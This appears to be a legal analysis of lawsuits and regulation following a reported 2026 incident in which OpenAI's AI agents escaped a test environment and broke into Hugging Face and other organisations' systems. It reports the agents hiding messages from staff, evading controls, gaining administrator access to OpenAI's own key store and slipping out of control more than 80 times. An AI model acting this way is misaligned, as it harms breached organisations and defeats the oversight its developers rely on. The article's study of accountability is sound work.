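Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the July break-in, but by late November 2026 a nonprofit and the state of California had. By then Florida had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards, and a group of nonprofits had sued five AI companies at once. Outsiders like these can seek court orders and internal documents, but they can't recover what the break-in cost Hugging Face. They might never have had a case if Hugging Face had kept quiet about it.

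### A nonprofit sues over its own lost hours

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, eleven weeks after the break-in ended. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. The quoted remarks don't mention Nvidia, which had agreed to buy Hugging Face almost four weeks earlier.

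Hugging Face may also be poorly equipped for lawsuits. EVOX Productions, which makes pictures of cars, won a default against it in a copyright case because Hugging Face didn't answer the complaint, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*. This gives some support to the claim by Hugging Face's chief executive that the company lacked the legal resources to sue OpenAI.

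Section 502, California's anti-hacking law, lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue for damages. Nobody hacked LASST, so it used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use that law to challenge a breach of almost any other law, including one the plaintiff could not enforce directly.

LASST says the break-in was unlawful because it violated section 502. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to pay for its unsafe decisions. As an example, it cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

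A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the practice cost it money or property. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff put other projects aside for dozens of hours to explain the break-in to officials, campaigners and the public, and had given three briefings by the time it sued. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI could reply that LASST spent far fewer hours, and that a group founded to work on AI safety would have given such briefings anyway.

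LASST would probably have lacked standing in federal court. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that an organisation can't gain standing just by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The order would largely repeat existing law, and OpenAI might not have violated it if its staff didn't know that their agents had left a test environment. The main benefit is that a judge could punish a violation as contempt of court, without a new lawsuit. An order to monitor every test would be more useful, and LASST's broader request that the court stop OpenAI's unfair practices might give the judge room to write one.

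LASST does not ask for damages, and it could not have collected Hugging Face's, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages. A court can order restitution, which means returning money or property the defendant obtained from the victim, but whatever Hugging Face spent on investigators and repairs did not go to OpenAI. The most LASST can expect to collect is its legal fees.

A win for LASST could still help Hugging Face recover damages. If a court finds that OpenAI violated section 502, Hugging Face could ask a later California court to treat the point as settled, because OpenAI would already have had a full chance to contest it. A ruling for OpenAI wouldn't bind Hugging Face, which is not a party to the case.

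OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). No court is known to have ruled yet, so LASST's standing remains untested.

LASST had no inside evidence when it sued. Much of its account comes from the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. If the case reaches discovery, LASST can ask for OpenAI's internal messages and subpoena Hugging Face for its server records. Nvidia could keep its new subsidiary from suing OpenAI, but it couldn't simply refuse to produce evidence for somebody else's case.

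### AB 316, the law against blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, bars OpenAI's most natural defence, which is that its agents caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues the agent's developer. The developer can't defend itself by saying nobody told the agent to do it. AB 316 still lets the developer argue that something else caused the loss, that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the hospital was partly at fault.

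AB 316 also bars only one excuse. A plaintiff suing under Section 502 must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly, which would depend on what people at OpenAI knew. AB 316 should help more in a negligence case, where the question is whether the company took reasonable care.

Its reference to harm "to the plaintiff" could cause trouble for LASST in particular. OpenAI could say that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST merely chose to spend time on the matter. A suit by Hugging Face would not have this problem.

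AB 316 may also matter to the labs' shareholders. Microsoft, for example, builds products on OpenAI's models, so it has modified or used the AI and would lose the defence.

### California calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which the state says OpenAI broke by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The other is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering conduct that endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river.

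The state didn't have to show that OpenAI's agents had harmed the state itself, because its interest in having companies obey its laws is enough. The Unfair Competition Law requires only private plaintiffs to show that they lost money. A private person suing over a public nuisance must likewise show a special injury, different from everyone else's, while a public official can sue on behalf of the community.

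California may have a small financial interest in protecting OpenAI, because its public pension funds hold shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. But the attorney general doesn't manage those funds and answers to voters rather than to investors.

The state also had better access to evidence than LASST, because it could issue subpoenas before suing. OpenAI did not cooperate fully, and the state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, it learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no single victim would have known.

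*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists several targets besides Hugging Face, including the code library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents obtained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Few seem likely to sue, since most probably suffered modest losses and each has a smaller interest in safer testing than they all have combined.

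California wants an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits, and "abatement", an order to end the nuisance. The total penalty depends mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the penalties would come to about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the state's claim is about misleading people, so a judge might count statements instead. California courts counted individual communications in an earlier case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and the penalties came to about $302 million.

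Abatement can be expensive too. California cities and counties sued three companies under public nuisance law over lead paint in old houses, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million. But lead paint is a continuing hazard in a known place, and OpenAI will presumably say it has already fixed its testing.

*Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the state had singled the company out over challenges that other major AI firms also face. He may be right that the problem is wider, but OpenAI's agents were the ones that broke into Hugging Face. No ruling in the case is known, and one would be surprising so soon, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond to a complaint.

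Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI because he helped secure its safety commitments during the 2025 restructuring. Those commitments are binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), but they evidently didn't prevent the break-in. Other states have also applied pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that demanded answers about the break-in.

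### Florida and Public Citizen ask courts to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the break-in. Its ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective product design and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The original case was mostly about how ChatGPT affects its users, especially children.

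On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, added the agents' hacking to his evidence and asked for a temporary injunction. He wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's argument that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

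Publicly calling for regulation does not amount to consenting to a court order, and a single state judge would struggle to decide what counts as an independent guardrail. Florida's narrower requests, such as parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, are much easier for a court to define and enforce.

In the latest known ruling, a federal judge in September sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That helps Florida, which chose the state court. There is no known decision on the temporary injunction.

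The American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

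Public Citizen is suing labs and a major shareholder together, which no injured company has tried. Its case is also the hardest of the four to win, because it has to persuade a judge that developing the technology is itself unlawful or unfair. LASST can point to a particular break-in and statute. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle broad questions of economic policy, and the defendants will probably argue that Public Citizen's case raises one. No ruling is known in this case either.

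### What each kind of plaintiff can do

| | Injured company | Nonprofit | State | Individual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Its own losses | Must show its own lost money or diverted work | A statute is usually enough | Own injury, or the death of a close relative |
| Money | Damages | Usually only legal fees | Penalties and sometimes profits, mostly for the state | Damages |
| Evidence | Its own records, then discovery | Public reports, then discovery | Subpoenas before suing, then discovery | Own or family records, then discovery |
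| Court orders | Can protect its own systems | Can cover the public | Can cover the public and require a clean-up | Possible, but most cases are about compensation |
| Quiet settlement | Easy | Possible, though supporters may object | Difficult, since terms are usually public | Easy |

Individual victims have the strongest claim to compensation, but only for their own injuries. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence, which she is contesting in federal court (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If she wins, the ruling could affect many cases about what chatbots tell people, but it would do little to settle whether a lab is responsible for hacking by its agents.

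Victims can also settle before a court decides anything. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families who blamed chatbots for harming their children, and did not publish the terms. A family with medical or funeral bills has good reasons to accept an offer, even if the public would have learned more from a trial.

A nonprofit or a state can't fully replace an injured company. Either can ask for better testing, and a state has more power to investigate than Hugging Face had. But neither can make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face, so some of the financial deterrent is missing. If the lab and the victim keep a break-in secret, a nonprofit or state won't know to sue, and a victim with a stake in the lab has one more reason to keep it secret.

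### Reporting incidents without waiting for a victim

Lawmakers can reduce that dependence by making labs report incidents to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

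SB 53's definition is narrow and may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hid messages from its staff and escaped a test environment, so the state could argue that the incident qualified, though the company could dispute that.

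From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

The main objection to all three laws is that the lab decides first whether an event must be reported. California also keeps the reports confidential, so they may help officials but not the press or other victims. Publishing a short notice of each incident, with the technical details removed, would partly fix this.

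### Protecting employees who speak up

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer can't punish employees who assess or manage safety risks if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

The California law's weakness is its limited coverage. It may not protect contractors, or a software engineer who discovers a problem outside her job. It also has a gap for employees of a lab's shareholders. If someone at a cloud company that owns part of a lab discovers that the lab is running dangerous tests on the cloud company's computers, she may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone.

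Whistleblowers are probably most useful for incidents that nobody else will disclose. But they can't obtain a remedy on their own, so a regulator or a plaintiff still has to act on what they reveal.

### Public enforcement and its limits

California's and Florida's lawsuits show that states can already sue under ordinary consumer and nuisance law. The FTC has also confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, as Bot Mutiny noted. State lawyers can sue even when the victim is unwilling to, and a lab can't hire them as suppliers.

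Officials have their own interests. Attorneys general are often elected, and a famous company is an attractive target, which is roughly OpenAI's complaint about California. Their offices also have limited staff and may settle early to free people for other work. Courts can also suspend new laws, as when an appeals court paused Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools while xAI appealed.

The EU has gone further by letting consumer organisations approved by a member state sue over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, without having to show that they lost anything themselves. LASST would not have needed to count its staff's hours under such a rule. Critics usually object that the rule encourages weak lawsuits, although requiring official approval keeps out most opportunists. A larger limitation here is that the rule protects consumers, so it might not help when the victim is another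 company.

### Disclosing stakes and releases

Outsiders could better judge why a company hasn't sued if they knew what it owned and which claims it had given up. American law requires companies to disclose a little of this. A corporation in a federal lawsuit must name any parent company and any listed company that owns at least 10% of its stock. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft, which owns about 27%, but not Nvidia, which owns about 3.5%. The rule exists so that judges can spot their own conflicts of interest. It doesn't make a plaintiff reveal that it owns part of the defendant, and it doesn't apply to a company that never goes to court.

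The drug industry has a better model. Since 2003, makers of brand-name and generic drugs have had to send many of their patent settlements to the FTC and the Justice Department within ten business days. The agreements stay confidential, but the FTC used them to estimate how long cheaper drugs were delayed when settlements included payments. A similar rule for AI would require labs to send regulators any release of legal claims they obtained from an injured company and to disclose any shares or contracts that came with it.

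No American state or EU law is known to require disclosure of settlements for AI. Companies would object that disclosure could make settlements harder to reach by revealing what they are willing to pay. Filing confidentially with a regulator would address most of that objection and cost very little compared with a lawsuit, but the public would still have to trust the regulator to notice a pattern.

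### What the shareholders have asked lawmakers for

Labs' shareholders can weaken or strengthen these substitutes through lobbying. Official American lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but not which side it took. The companies' own statements are more informative, and they don't all favor the same side.

Microsoft supported strict rules in 2023. Its paper *Governing AI* proposed government licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. That September its president, Brad Smith, testified in favour of a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included a licensing body and a right for injured people to sue AI companies. Microsoft had already invested heavily in OpenAI, so a stake does not automatically make an owner oppose liability. Licensing could also have protected Microsoft and OpenAI from smaller competitors, which might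 not have been able to afford it.

While he controlled xAI, Elon Musk backed a stricter bill, California's SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers of very large models over serious harm. In August 2024 he wrote that California should probably pass it, although he called it a tough decision. Google and Meta raised concerns in letters, and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

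In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked for rules that would leave more responsibility with its customers, saying that companies deploying a model were often better placed than its developer to manage the risks. It also asked the federal government to override conflicting state laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry.

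The biggest fight was over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The proposal made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology, so California could probably still have sued OpenAI over nuisance and misleading statements. AB 316 and SB 53 apply specifically to AI and would have been much more vulnerable to the ban. The ban could therefore have removed the rules that help outside plaintiffs most, while leaving the injured company's right to sue largely intact.

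Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted some European safety obligations in 2025 when they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes incident reporting. xAI signed the code's safety chapter. The code is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with mandatory duties, so signing it was a smaller concession than supporting a new law would have been.

These positions all predate the Hugging Face break-in, and some may have changed. They also come from companies that develop AI themselves. Google would have reason to oppose liability for developers even if it sold all its Anthropic shares, so its lobbying is weak evidence of how the stake itself affects its position.
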